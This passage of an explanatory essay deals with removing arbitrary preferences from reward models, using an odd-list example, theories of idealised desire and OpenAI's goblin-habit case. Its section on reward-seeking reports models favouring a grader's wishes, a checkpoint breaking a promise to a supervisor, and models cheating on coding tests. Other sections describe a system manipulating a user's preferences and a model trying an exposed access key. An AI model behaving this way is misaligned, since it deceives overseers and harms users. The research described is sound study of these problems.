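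For the same reason, the system keeps a preference that the raters really hold. If they had chosen the odd list in 28 of 40 pairs, the probability that they care would have risen from 30% to 92%. The system has no separate standard for rejecting the preference as arbitrary. Even if there were a reason for the raters to give up their preference for odd lists, the system would keep writing them until the raters gave it up.

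The design also assumes that choices are evidence of what people want, which choices alone can't establish. The system must give the truth some initial probability, because no evidence can raise a probability that starts at zero. The calculation treats all raters as alike. The developers must also manage to give the system this goal. The raters' approval is much easier to reward than the satisfaction of their wishes, so a system might learn to pursue approval instead.

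### Systems that follow the grader

Reinforcement learning doesn't always produce the goal that the reward suggests. In one experiment, researchers rewarded a game-playing agent for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run to the right. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, cites this case and studies another possibility, that a model learns to seek a good score from its grader. A grader is whatever scores the output, such as a reward model or an automatic test. In the paper, a model is reward-seeking to the degree that it represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards.

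Reward-seeking differs from reward hacking, in which a model earns reward in a way its developers didn't intend. Meinke (2026) explains in *Alex Meinke's Shortform* that a model can do either without the other. A model that steers a boat in circles to collect points in a racing game is reward hacking, but it has no concept of a grader. A model that could cheat on a coding test but refrains because a grader might notice is reward-seeking, even though it behaves as its developers wanted.

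As long as the grader rewards what users want, a model that serves users and a model that serves the grader produce the same outputs. Højmark and colleagues therefore changed what models believed about the grader. They generated thousands of fictional memos, articles and other documents about what the grader and some other party preferred, then trained two copies of a model on opposite versions. One copy might learn that the grader prefers double quotation marks in code and users prefer single ones, and the other copy the reverse. The measure is

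rate of double quotes when the grader likes them and users don't − rate of double quotes when users like them and the grader doesn't

A positive gap means the model follows the grader's preference over the user's. The documents have to give the grader and users conflicting preferences, because a model that learns only the grader's preference may treat it as the users' preference too. The researchers chose features with no right answer, so preferences about them are about as arbitrary as a preference for odd numbers. Besides quotation marks, they used two ways of building a list in Python and two ways of handling errors.

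To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b: one to please users, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The gaps mostly matched the party each version was trained to please, but on three of four sets of tasks, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers also tested a version of the same model that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to hack rewards. On one coding feature, its average gap in favour of the grader was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model.

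The researchers then tested four checkpoints (saved versions) from a training run for OpenAI's o3 model. The run was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, later checkpoints sided with the grader more than early ones did, whether the documents set the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional European law. When the documents set two of those three against each other instead, the gap changed much less. The trend was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks and mixed on the other two.

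Højmark and colleagues also tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool it needed to complete its task. When, according to the documents, the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, a late checkpoint broke its promise 87% of the time. With the roles reversed, it did so 9% of the time. The figures for an early checkpoint were 40% and 24%. In log-odds, the scale on which the bonus for odd lists is 0.8, the gap grew from about 0.7 at the early checkpoint to 4.2 at the late one.

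*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account by the same team, describes a late checkpoint that had to give a random odd number. Stray text in the prompt suggested that a grader rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4. This is a single striking example, so the experiments with opposite beliefs are better evidence.

It isn't clear how general the trend is. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (December 2026), by a researcher writing as vigji, describes an attempt to reproduce it during a training course. The project used Ai2's *Olmo 3* (2025), an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning with automatically checkable rewards, and did not find the effect. One course project on a different model doesn't overturn the o3 result, since the two models' training may have differed in many ways, but it counts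 against assuming that reinforcement learning always has this effect. Two days later, Meinke wrote that models are now "pretty convergently" reward-seeking, which looks too strong if Olmo 3 is an exception.

If a policy writes odd lists because it thinks the grader likes them, it will stop as soon as it thinks the grader has changed. Developers might take this for a successful correction. But the policy hasn't found any fault with odd lists or learned anything about what readers want, and it would go back to them if it thought the grader had changed back. The difference between the three kinds of system shows when their beliefs change:

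| What the system aims at | It learns that raters never cared about odd lists | It comes to believe that the grader now rewards even lists, though raters prefer odd ones | It believes nobody is grading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odd lists for their own sake | Keeps writing them | Keeps writing them, unless it fears retraining | Keeps writing them |
| What raters want | Stops favouring them | Keeps writing them | Continues to follow the raters' wishes |
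| The grader's approval | Stops only if it expects the grader to change | Switches to even lists | Hard to predict |

The first kind of system is hard to recognise because a model may do what the grader rewards only to avoid being retrained. Højmark and colleagues' definition covers both models that value the grader's approval for its own sake and models that seek it to protect another goal, for example by avoiding modification. A policy that understood its training and wanted lists with an odd number of items for their own sake could write even-numbered lists while the grader rewarded them, then return to five-item lists after training.

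## Deciding whether to keep, confine or remove the preference

Even if neither the rater nor the policy has reason to give up a liking for odd-numbered lists, developers still have to decide what to do about the 0.8 bonus, and they have four main options. They can leave it as the reward model learned it, or apply it only when the assistant is serving someone who likes odd lists. They can try to work out what people would want on reflection and train on that. Or they can set standards for the assistant's job and allow the preference only where it meets them.

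Two other preferences help show how these choices differ. One rater dislikes coriander and prefers recipes without it. Another enjoys seeing beginners humiliated and picks whichever answer mocks the person asking. She knows how much this hurts people and would still want it however long she thought about it.

### Taking preferences as they come

Developers who train a reward function on people's preferences as given can use the data they already have and don't have to judge anyone's taste. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, writes that a system that tracks people's choices could react sensibly in real time and avoid doing things nobody wants.

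But Gabriel also thinks that choices are a poor guide to what a system ought to do. People choose things that harm them, for example out of ignorance or addiction. They have preferences about how other people live, and some of these are malicious. People who have had few opportunities may learn to want less than they deserve, so a system that relies on their choices could help keep them deprived. These problems mostly don't apply to a liking for odd lists, but they do apply to a liking for mockery, and if enough raters share it, the policy will learn to mock beginners.

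A fixed reward function also ignores the fact that preferences change. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, let a person's reward function vary over time, partly in response to what the AI system does. In one of their examples, a system can either show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob initially rates being shown them at −100, but seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates each further showing at +100. Suppose that the system maximises the sum of Bob's ratings at the time, and that leaving him alone is worth 0. After n rounds of conspiracy theories the total is

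−100 + 100(n − 1)

The total is 0 after two rounds and 100 after three, so a system that plans at least three rounds ahead will convert Bob. Developers could prevent this by using his initial ratings throughout. But if he was already a conspiracy theorist when they collected the ratings, the system would try to keep him that way, and would draw him back in if he lost interest.

Something similar could happen with lists. Suppose a user rates each pointless fifth step at −0.5, but ten padded lists would give him a taste for odd numbers that adds 0.8 to his rating of each later one. The first ten lists lower his total by 5 and each later list raises it by 0.3, so the total becomes positive after 17 more. A policy that maximised his total rating over a long enough period could create an odd preference and then satisfy it.

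Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for deciding which of a person's changing preferences should count. They find that each rule either rewards influence people might not want or is so restrictive that following it often means doing nothing. They say ordinary RLHF resembles a rule that counts only the person's final view, because raters judge finished answers. Such a rule can reward a model for flattering raters into approval.

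One of the researchers' rules allows behaviour only if every reward function the person might come to have rates it at least as highly as doing nothing. In Bob's case, that means leaving him alone. But the rule may be too lenient about lists, since even a user who hates padding would usually prefer a padded answer to no answer.

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, object that inaction always passes this test, so the rule would often recommend it. They think AI systems can't avoid influencing preferences, and propose limits on that influence. They divide preferences into four layers: momentary wants, practical goals, commitments that form part of a person's identity, and abstract values. A system could try to improve someone's life only if doing so didn't create too much conflict between these layers or leave the person with too much regret.

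The paper is a mathematical sketch with no experiments. Its limit on regret is weak because it relies on the preferences the person ends up with, which the system may have shaped. Bob the conspiracy theorist, for example, might approve of everything that happened to him. Kanwal and Tran also want to restrict manipulation, which would help in Bob's case, but developers would have to distinguish manipulation from ordinary influence.

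### Serving only the person who has the preference

Developers could keep the 0.8 bonus but apply it only to users who like odd lists. Let m be 1 for those users and 0 for everyone else. The score of an answer x is then

r(x) = q(x) + 0.8 · m · o(x)

where q is quality and o is 1 for an odd list. The padded router instructions now go only to users who like odd numbers, and everyone else gets the four-step version. This also works well for coriander. One person's dislike of it is no reason to leave it out of everybody's recipes, but it is a good reason to leave it out of hers.

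In *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, Dale and Saad (2024) suggest that how far a system should follow one person's preferences depends on whom it can affect. It may be fine for a personal assistant to follow its user's preferences if it can significantly affect only that user, but a system that could shape humanity's whole future shouldn't depend on anyone's whims.

Many ordinary requests fall in between. When the rater asks for phone instructions for her father, she is the user, but he has to follow them. The value of m should therefore depend on who will use the list, not only on who asked for it. Confining the preference for mockery wouldn't make it harmless either, because the rater could use her own assistant to write cruel messages to beginners.

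Even one person may want different things at different times. Carroll and colleagues imagine Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore that and order fast food. A rule that the assistant should serve Alice's preferences doesn't determine which request it should follow.

### What people would want on reflection

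Yudkowsky (2004) made the main proposal for idealising preferences in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, as a goal for an extremely advanced AI system. He defines this volition as "our wish if we knew more, thought faster", were more like the people we wish to be, and had spent longer growing up together (*Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* quotes the full definition). The system would act where the resulting wishes agree.

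The Arbital website's entry *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* describes a later version. The AI would do what existing people would want it to do if they knew everything it knew, could think as fast as it did, and had perfect self-knowledge and better self-control. It would do this to the extent that most of them would want the same things. The entry recommends this approach only for developers who are extremely confident that they can give an AI complicated goals.

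A reflectively stable liking for odd lists would survive Yudkowsky's conditions of extra knowledge and clearer thinking. Some of his other conditions are more demanding, since the rater might have developed different tastes by growing up with different people. But oddness itself doesn't count against a preference under any of the conditions.

Whether the system acts on her preference depends on what everyone else wants. Suppose one person in 50 likes odd lists by 0.8 and the others don't care. The average bonus is 0.8/50 = 0.016, which is enough to decide between equally good lists but not to justify noticeable padding. If two of the others like even lists by the same amount, the average becomes −0.016, and the system chooses the even list when both are equally good.

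Yudkowsky's *What I Think, If Not Why*, however, describes coherent extrapolated volition as an AI considering where everyone's reflection might end and adopting the values with "the most coherent support" among those possibilities, rather than taking an average. Most people would probably have no view about the number of items in a list, but they might well want others to have harmless things they enjoy. The system could then write odd lists for the people who like them, which is the same result developers would get by confining the preference.

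The preference for mockery is stable too, so reflection doesn't remove it. The system would refuse to act on it only because other people, including the beginners, would want it to. Gabriel, citing Hume, raises this problem for informed preferences in general. If most people still wanted to humiliate a minority after reflecting, the procedure itself would not protect the minority.

The result may also depend on the kind of reflection developers have in mind. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* contrasts a hunter-gatherer who wants to hunt well and become chief with a computer scientist who wants to know whether a huge random board in Conway's Game of Life would eventually empty. If people's concerns depend this much on their society, imagining them in a different one could change the result. Carroll and colleagues class Yudkowsky's proposal among rules that treat one reward function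 as the correct one, and note that choosing it requires a normative judgement.

### Why idealise at all?

Developers who replace raters' actual preferences with idealised ones should be able to explain why the idealised ones have more authority. Enoch's *Why Idealize?* (2005) argues that desire-based theorists can't easily do this. Sobel's *Subjectivism and Idealization* (2009) sets out the argument, which compares desires to a watch. Charging a watch's battery makes it a better guide to the time because the time doesn't depend on the watch. If whatever the watch showed were automatically correct, the watch would need no improvement.

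If desires make things good for people, it isn't clear why anyone should consult better-informed desires instead of actual ones. Better-informed desires give more plausible answers, but Enoch thinks that using them for that reason alone is ad hoc. He accepts that theorists who openly propose to revise our ordinary ideas about value are in a better position.

Sobel replies with the example of a careful test to find someone's favourite ice cream. The testers might have her cleanse her palate between flavours and vary the order in which she tries them. They do this to give her an accurate impression of each flavour, and they needn't assume that there is a correct favourite apart from what she likes. Sobel thinks idealisation serves the same purpose for other desires. If someone would stop wanting a thing once she knew what it was like, her desire was, in a sense, not for that thing as it really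 is. Enoch stands by the objection in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

Sobel's reply seems good enough to justify correcting people's impressions of the options, and it suggests a simple experiment. A rater can judge router instructions without ever following them, so developers could ask her to reset a router using the four-step version and then the five-step version before she chooses. If she still picks the five-step version, she wants it as it really is.

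But the reply doesn't support everything in Yudkowsky's proposal. Knowing more can show people what their options are like, whereas growing up together might give them different desires about options they already understand. In *How to be a Subjectivist*, Sobel (2017) imagines a rule that counts only the desires a person has while wearing a hat. The rule doesn't assume that any particular thing is worth wanting, but it is still arbitrary because it doesn't reveal the person's own concerns. Developers who predict that a rater would give up odd lists after proper reflection therefore have to show that the kind of reflection they have in mind reveals what the rater herself cares about.

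### When an origin counts against a preference

If developers can't find fault with what a rater wants, they might object to how she came to want it. Dale and Saad discuss evolutionary debunking arguments, which challenge people's values in this way. In their example, someone believes that baobab trees are native to Australia, then learns that she was given a pill designed to produce this belief. The belief could still be true, but she should no longer think it justified, because the process that produced it had nothing to do with its truth.

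According to debunking arguments, natural selection is like the pill. If it shaped our values and doesn't track moral truth, our values are unjustified. Local versions of the argument apply to particular values, such as retribution or favouring humans over other animals, while global versions apply to all moral values. Dale and Saad describe debunking arguments as extremely controversial, and the global ones as arguably the least plausible.

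This kind of argument works against a rater who believes that odd lists are clearer. If she acquired that belief at a magazine that used odd lists only to fit its page layout, she should doubt it. But if the magazine merely left her fond of odd lists, she holds no belief that this history could undermine. Many ordinary tastes also have accidental origins. A dislike of coriander may come partly from a person's genes, but that is no reason to ignore it when cooking for her.

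If the bonus for odd lists came from the base model or from a coincidence in the training data, no human ever had the preference, so developers can remove the bonus without overruling anybody.

Dale and Saad also worry that an AI system might take debunking arguments too far. Suppose developers train a system to reject bias against animals because it comes from our tribal tendencies. The system might then reject other values with the same origin, perhaps including warranted beliefs about the importance of friends and family. It might also question every value its developers gave it, since evolution shaped the developers too.

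Dale and Saad would therefore rather a system change its values too little in response to debunking arguments than too much. A bad response could make a safe system dangerous, and even a correct one won't make a dangerous system safe. They also want human overseers to be able to correct the system's mistakes. Their caution is relevant to developers too. A strange history is a reason to re-examine a preference, but removing every preference that has one would remove many that people rightly care about.

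### Standards for the job

Philosophers disagree about whether rationality requires people to choose worthwhile ends, and about which ends are worthwhile. Gabriel therefore looks for principles that people with different moral beliefs could endorse, and argues that developers should find them by a fair process instead of trying to identify the true moral theory.

Gabriel's examples of principles include John Stuart Mill's harm principle, which lets people act as they wish unless they harm someone else. An assistant that followed it could leave out the coriander, write odd lists for people who want them, and refuse to mock beginners, without anyone having to decide whether odd things are worth wanting.

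Zhi-Xuan and colleagues criticise developers for confusing people's overall preferences with their judgements about particular norms. A rater who likes odd numbers may pick the five-step version of some router instructions when developers ask which she prefers, but she can pick the four-step version as clearer without giving up that taste. The standards depend on a system's role, so a program that writes haiku should prefer three lines to four, but a program that writes router instructions has no such reason to prefer an odd number of steps.

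Developers still need a way to find out which standards people would accept. Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Preferences*, draft these standards from the reasons raters give for their choices, because a choice alone can fit several principles. In one of their examples, a user types "I have a flurk in my glooben!" and two answers politely ask what this means. The rater preferred the longer answer and wrote that the other sounded dismissive when it asked the user to rephrase the question in English. Without her explanation, one might guess that she wanted more detail.

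In Bell and colleagues' method, a language model rewrites each reason as a general principle. An algorithm groups similar principles, the model summarises each group, and the method keeps the summaries that best predict the raters' choices. Questions of safety or fairness rarely come up in ordinary conversations, so Bell and colleagues add principles from a survey about how AI should behave. In the experiment, they took five principles from each source.

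The researchers compared this list with one from an earlier method that infers principles from choices alone. Of 51 people who read both lists, 41 preferred the new one for themselves and 40 preferred it for governing AI in the United States. But when another 50 people rated principles one at a time, those from the new list did no better. The researchers think the combination of principles matters, and some participants said they liked the list's attention to false information and ethics. The comparison doesn't show how much the raters' reasons helped, because only the new list included the survey principles.

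Raters' reasons would still help developers decide how to handle a preference for lists with an odd number of items. If a rater writes "editors proofread these", developers can correct the false belief. A rater who writes "I just like five" is expressing a taste, which gives developers little basis for a standard that applies to everyone. Bell and colleagues stress that their method produces only candidates, and that developers should check with the people affected before using them.

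The four choices lead to different results for the three preferences:

| Choice | Odd lists | No coriander | Mocking beginners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learn preferences as given | Other users may get padded lists | Other users may lose an ingredient they like | The policy may mock beginners |
| Serve only the person who has the preference | She gets odd lists for her own use | Her own recipes leave it out | She can still use the assistant to hurt others |
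| Learn what people would want on reflection | She gets them unless others' wishes outweigh hers | She gets her recipes unless others' wishes outweigh hers | The assistant refuses only if others' wishes outweigh hers |
| Train to standards for the role | Allowed on request, or when the list is no worse for its reader | Allowed on request | The assistant refuses |

For a general-purpose assistant, removing the preference looks best, provided that the standards allow personal requests. The developers would remove the 0.8 bonus from the reward model they use for everyone, and a user who likes odd lists could ask for them. For a private assistant whose only user likes odd lists, the developers could keep the bonus.

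### Minority preferences that look like noise

A simpler rule, discarding any preference that few raters share, could remove one that those raters have good reason to hold. Suppose that 2% of raters are blind and always choose answers without tables, because their screen readers handle tables badly. The other raters choose either version equally often. Answers without tables win 51% of the time, which gives them a bonus of only ln(0.51/0.49) = 0.04. With 1,000 judgements, the margin of error is about three percentage points, so this result cannot be distinguished from no preference.

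If 2% of raters always chose odd lists and the others didn't care, the overall figures would be the same. Developers who ignored every effect this small would treat both preferences as noise, although only one affects whether some people can use the answer.

Even methods that try to preserve unusual views can put rare concerns at a disadvantage. Bell and colleagues score a principle from raters' reasons by dividing the number of choices it predicts correctly by nine more than the number it is relevant to. A principle that is right about all ten relevant choices scores 10/19, or 0.53. One that is right about 600 out of 1,000 scores 600/1,009, or 0.59. Adding nine guards against flukes, but it can also rank a rare principle that is always right below a common one that is wrong 40% of the time.

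Bell and colleagues group the survey answers with a method meant to represent different sets of values fairly. But they choose the number of groups by assuming that each should represent at least three data points, so a concern that only one person raised may not get its own group.

Developers can guard against this by looking at each rater's choices separately and asking those with unusual patterns for their reasons. The blind raters could explain that tables are hard for them to read, which is a reason to change the standard for every answer a blind person might use. The rater who likes odd numbers has no such reason, but she can still ask for lists of five.

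## Removing a preference and checking the result: the goblin case at OpenAI

To remove a preference, developers have to find where it entered training, change something there, and check that the preference is gone. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (29 April 2026) describes one attempt in unusual detail. The company's language models had developed a habit of comparing things to goblins, gremlins and other creatures.

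### From a verbal tic to a reward signal

OpenAI first measured the habit in November 2025, after it launched GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was overfamiliar, so staff checked it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked them to include those words in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%, but the level didn't seem alarming.

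The increase was bigger with GPT-5.4, and staff found that most goblin mentions came from Nerdy, one of the personalities ChatGPT users could choose. Its instructions were to be playful and to enjoy the strangeness of the world. Nerdy produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, or about 78 times as many per response as the rest of ChatGPT. PC Gamer's *'Where the goblins came from'* reports that from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, mentions rose by 3,881% with Nerdy, 737% with Quirky and 265% with Friendly, and fell with Efficient and Professional. If the models had just picked up an internet fashion, the increase should have been more even across personalities.

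Staff then used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to compare outputs that the model had produced for the same tasks during reinforcement learning. In 76.2% of the datasets they audited, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to score outputs with "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than outputs without. The reward was encouraging answers that mentioned these creatures, though not necessarily because of the words themselves, since those answers may also have been more playful in other ways. A paired test that changes only one feature, such as swapping "goblin" for "glitch" and scoring the answer again, would give stronger evidence of how much the word itself affected the score.

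That reward applied only when the Nerdy instructions were present. But OpenAI found that as creature mentions increased during training in samples with those instructions, they increased by nearly the same proportion in samples without the instructions.

### How a habit reaches later models

OpenAI explains the spread as a feedback loop. The reward favours a playful style, and some of the rewarded answers mention creatures, so the policy starts mentioning them more often. Developers then reuse some of its answers for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate examples, and the resulting model mentions creatures even more readily. When staff searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, they found many examples containing goblins and gremlins.

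The bonus for odd lists shows how such a loop could compound. In the exact solution for RLHF, a bonus of 0.8 multiplies the starting odds of an odd list by exp(0.8/β). If the next model learns from this policy's answers, its starting odds already include the habit. After n rounds with the same bonus, the odds are

original odds × exp(0.8n/β)

If half the lists are odd at the start and β = 1, odd lists make up 69% of the total after one round, 83% after two and 92% after three. If developers then delete the bonus, the next model still starts at 92% and nothing lowers that share, so they also have to correct the examples. Real models learn from many sources besides their predecessors' answers, so the effect would normally be weaker.

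Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, re-created the goblin habit in two small open models. They generated answers in the voice of a nerdy mentor who always mentioned a goblin, then trained copies of each model on these answers under different system prompts (the instructions that come before a conversation). They then counted mentions of goblins under prompts they hadn't used in training.

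How far the habit spread depended on the training prompt. Training with "You are a helpful assistant", which hardly changes a model's usual character, spread the habit widely, while prompts that gave the model a very different character tended to limit the spread. Across goblins and three other behaviours, the average correlation between a prompt's distance from the default character and how well it limited the spread was 0.72 in one model and 0.59 in the other.

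Earlier training also affected how far the habit spread from one character to other prompts. Models trained under one of three characters mentioned goblins in 63.8% of answers under that character but in only 0.4% under other prompts. The researchers then repeated the training on a model that had already learned the habit without a system prompt and mentioned goblins in 46.4% of answers under the other prompts. This time, the training raised the rate under those prompts by about 22 percentage points, to 68.0%.

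This fits OpenAI's explanation, since a habit that enters a model's ordinary behaviour through fine-tuning data could make the effects of later training under a special personality spread further. But the experiment supports only part of the loop, because the small models learned the goblin habit by imitation, while OpenAI's model first learned it from a reward.

### What each remedy changed

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026. This changed the instructions that ChatGPT users could select and left the model unchanged. Goblin mentions in GPT-5.4 dropped, as one would expect if two-thirds of them came from Nerdy.

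Two other remedies changed how OpenAI trained later models. Staff removed the reinforcement learning reward that favoured creatures. They also filtered examples with creature words out of the training data, so that new models wouldn't learn the habit by imitation. Choosing which words to filter took some judgement, because "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" turned out to be overused as well, while most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

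These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, which had started training before anyone found the cause. It never had a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI employees noticed the habit as soon as they tested the model in Codex, and the company added an instruction there to limit it. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes the instruction, which bans mentioning goblins, pigeons and other creatures "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query". OpenAI also published a command that removes the ban.

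An instruction changes a model's answers without removing the trained tendency, which can still affect them. In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues trained a model to accept harmful requests. With no system prompt, it accepted all of them, and when told to refuse, it still accepted 26.2%. The original model, given the same instruction, accepted none.

### Whose preference it was

OpenAI traced the habit to a reward but hasn't said why that reward favoured creatures. Before OpenAI published its explanation, people online guessed that a few human raters were fond of goblins, and *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* collects some of these guesses. They may be right, but a reward for playfulness could also favour goblins because goblins often appear in playful writing, much as people chose answers with jargon when they probably wanted expertise. The developers had no such preference, since OpenAI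 describes the high rewards for creatures as unintentional.

From the developers' point of view, the reward was a mistake. They wanted a playful style but were rewarding one sign of it, even in answers where that sign didn't belong. Their mistake was like that of the rater who chose odd lists because she thought editors proofread only those.

OpenAI concedes that a single "little goblin" could be charming, and someone writing a fantasy story may need several. These are reasons to produce goblins when they suit the request, but they don't justify a reward that also puts goblins into answers about file formats. The models still had the habit as they became more capable, so someone had to remove it.

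The developers compared what the reward encouraged with what they had meant to encourage, and the two didn't match. They didn't need a theory of irrational desires to remove the preference, so Hume and Parfit could have agreed on the repair despite disagreeing about whether desires themselves can be irrational.

### If users had wanted the goblins

Suppose most users did want creatures such as goblins in their answers, even after learning how often the creatures appear and comparing answers with and without them. The reward would then match a stable preference, and developers could no longer call it a mistake about what users want. In most cases, they could avoid judging the preference by including creatures only for the users who want them.

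That becomes harder when the preference harms the person who holds it. A user might know that he makes more errors on his tax return when the instructions are full of goblins, and not even enjoy the goblins, but still want them for their own sake. Many desire-based theorists would say that if he wants them enough, he has most reason to ask for them. Parfit would say that he is giving up clear instructions for something that is in no way worth wanting.

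It is now an open question whether anything is wrong with his preference, and developers can't settle it by auditing the reward. They could still refuse to put goblins in tax instructions because those instructions should be clear. But if they told him he had reason to stop wanting goblins, they would be agreeing with Parfit.

### Whether the fix was superficial

PC Gamer called the Codex instruction a "band aid" and doubted that OpenAI had dealt with the root cause. That description of the instruction is fair, but PC Gamer overlooked that OpenAI also removed the reward and filtered the data. Those steps are aimed at the cause, though they can only help models that OpenAI trains afterwards.

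ChatGPT continued to mention goblins after OpenAI's announcement. On 5 May, TidBITS's *ChatGPT’s Goblin Obsession Evades OpenAI’s Fixes* (2026) described a long conversation about a presentation in which ChatGPT wrote lines such as "The spreadsheet goblin is still a goblin." The writer added a ban on goblins to his own settings. The article appeared less than a week after OpenAI's account, when GPT-5.5 was the newest model, so it shows that the habit persisted in use, but not that the changes to training had failed. OpenAI's April account doesn't show that the changes worked either, because it contains no results for a model trained after them.

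The criticism is stronger when directed at the training process. OpenAI retired Nerdy more than three months after the first measurements, and GPT-5.5 started training before anyone understood the problem. OpenAI has removed one reward that favoured creatures, but the next tic could spread in the same way if developers keep reusing models' answers as training examples. OpenAI says that the investigation produced new tools for auditing models, which may at least shorten the delay.

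After the goblin case, OpenAI released a framework in September that is meant to get odd behaviour reported publicly sooner, whether or not the company has explained or fixed it (Pearl, 2026, *'Be Transparent Only If Asked'*). The first six reports were about more serious matters than goblins, such as a model that tried to use an exposed access key.

Outsiders can notice a tic early but can rarely explain it. In August, TechRadar's *ChatGPT has suddenly started dropping a lot more f-bombs lately* reported that ChatGPT had begun swearing unprompted. The writer's colleagues had noticed it too, and he found two Reddit threads about it. But he had already said "God damn" in his own conversation, so the model may have been matching his tone. Only someone with records of many conversations could tell whether swearing had increased.

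### Other repairs, with measured results

Zhao and colleagues also tested a way to stop a habit from spreading to other prompts. While training a model under one prompt, they penalised it for drifting from its original answers when there was no system prompt. With "You are a helpful assistant" as the training prompt, this cut goblin mentions under other prompts from 39.4% to 4.5% in one model and from 50.5% to 6.1% in the other. The method limited the spread of the habit but did not remove it, as goblin mentions stayed above 60% under the training prompt itself.

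The penalty had a larger effect in reinforcement learning. On coding problems where a model could cheat by supplying its own test, ordinary training led to cheating in 42% to 55% of answers, depending on the prompt. Telling the model not to cheat made no difference. With the penalty, cheating fell to at most 0.2% under every prompt, and accuracy was about the same as with ordinary training. The researchers suspect that, with the penalty, the model tried cheating too rarely for the reward to reinforce it.

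A similar penalty might have confined the goblin habit to OpenAI's Nerdy personality. But such a penalty preserves whatever the model did before, so it works only if the model's ordinary behaviour is free of the habit when training starts.

Other methods repair the reward model. *RewardExplainer* used 50 pairs of answers to identify six features that one reward model might overvalue, including polished language and numerical statements of uncertainty. Further training based on such findings improved three reward models' scores on two tests of bias and largely preserved their general ability.

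A better reward model doesn't guarantee a better policy. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) adjusts selected neurons in a reward model while it scores answers. Training the language model Gemma 2 with one reward model made its answers 16% longer without the adjustment and 14% longer with it. With a second reward model, the adjustment made almost no difference to length. The paper takes these small changes as a sign that the method leaves useful neurons alone, but they also mean that it did little to shorten answers.

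### Checking that a preference has gone

Developers who remove the bonus for odd lists can start by rescoring the edited pairs that revealed it. The gap in scores should now be close to zero, but a repair can pass this necessary check and still fail. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) proves that no test on a fixed set of answers can reliably distinguish a successful repair from one that shifts the problem to another feature, even if the testers know how good every answer is. A policy trained with the repaired reward will write different answers from those in the test, and its answers will depend partly on the model it started from.

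They also showed this happening when they trained a small Llama model with a reward that subtracted points for length. Average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens (words or pieces of words), as intended. But the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on open-ended factual questions dropped from 56% to 41%. Multiple-choice accuracy didn't change, so a developer who checked only length and multiple-choice questions would have reported a success. Training without the length penalty caused neither problem.

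Lamparth and colleagues therefore recommend using the repaired reward to train a policy, or at least to pick the best of several answers, and repeating this with two or more starting models. They recommend then measuring quality and related features, including length, confidence and sycophancy. They surveyed 30 published repairs and found none with enough of these results reported to show that it had worked. Even a full set of measurements can rule out only the substitutions that someone thought to measure.

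The obvious features related to goblins are raccoons and pigeons. A preference for lists with an odd number of items might be related to odd numbers of paragraphs or headings, which a search for particular words would miss. *UNMASK* can search for structural features such as the number of items in a list. In one part of its test set, it found nothing among 95 candidates, which could mean that there was nothing to find or that its categories couldn't describe what was there.

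Word filters also miss sentence patterns. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026) discusses language models' overuse of a figure of speech in which a writer corrects a phrase to make it more emphatic. It suggests that preference training may contribute, but does not compare models before and after such training.

The test conditions matter as much as the features. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* describes about an hour of attempts, made before OpenAI's explanation appeared, to get five GPT models to mention goblins. Without a system prompt, the models mentioned goblins in only 2 of 50 answers when asked what they would like to discuss about fantasy and adventure, and GPT-5.5 never did. When asked for a favourite word beginning with "g" and ending with "n", GPT-5.2 chose "goblin" eight times out of ten and GPT-5.5 never did. *Goblin Mode* concluded that the habit probably didn't come from RLHF. But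 the comparison site Arena had found the habit in its own traffic, and OpenAI soon traced it to a reward.

People had noticed the habit in coding work and long conversations, so short questions were a poor test of it. Ten answers are also too few, because a model that mentions goblins in a quarter of its answers has about a 6% chance of giving ten in a row that don't mention them. To be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 1,000, developers need about 3,000 answers without goblins for each kind of use they care about.

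Developers also have to repeat the tests on later models, because training on answers written by an old model can bring the habit back. It helps to search the examples for goblins before training begins, when they can still be removed by deleting the lines that mention them.
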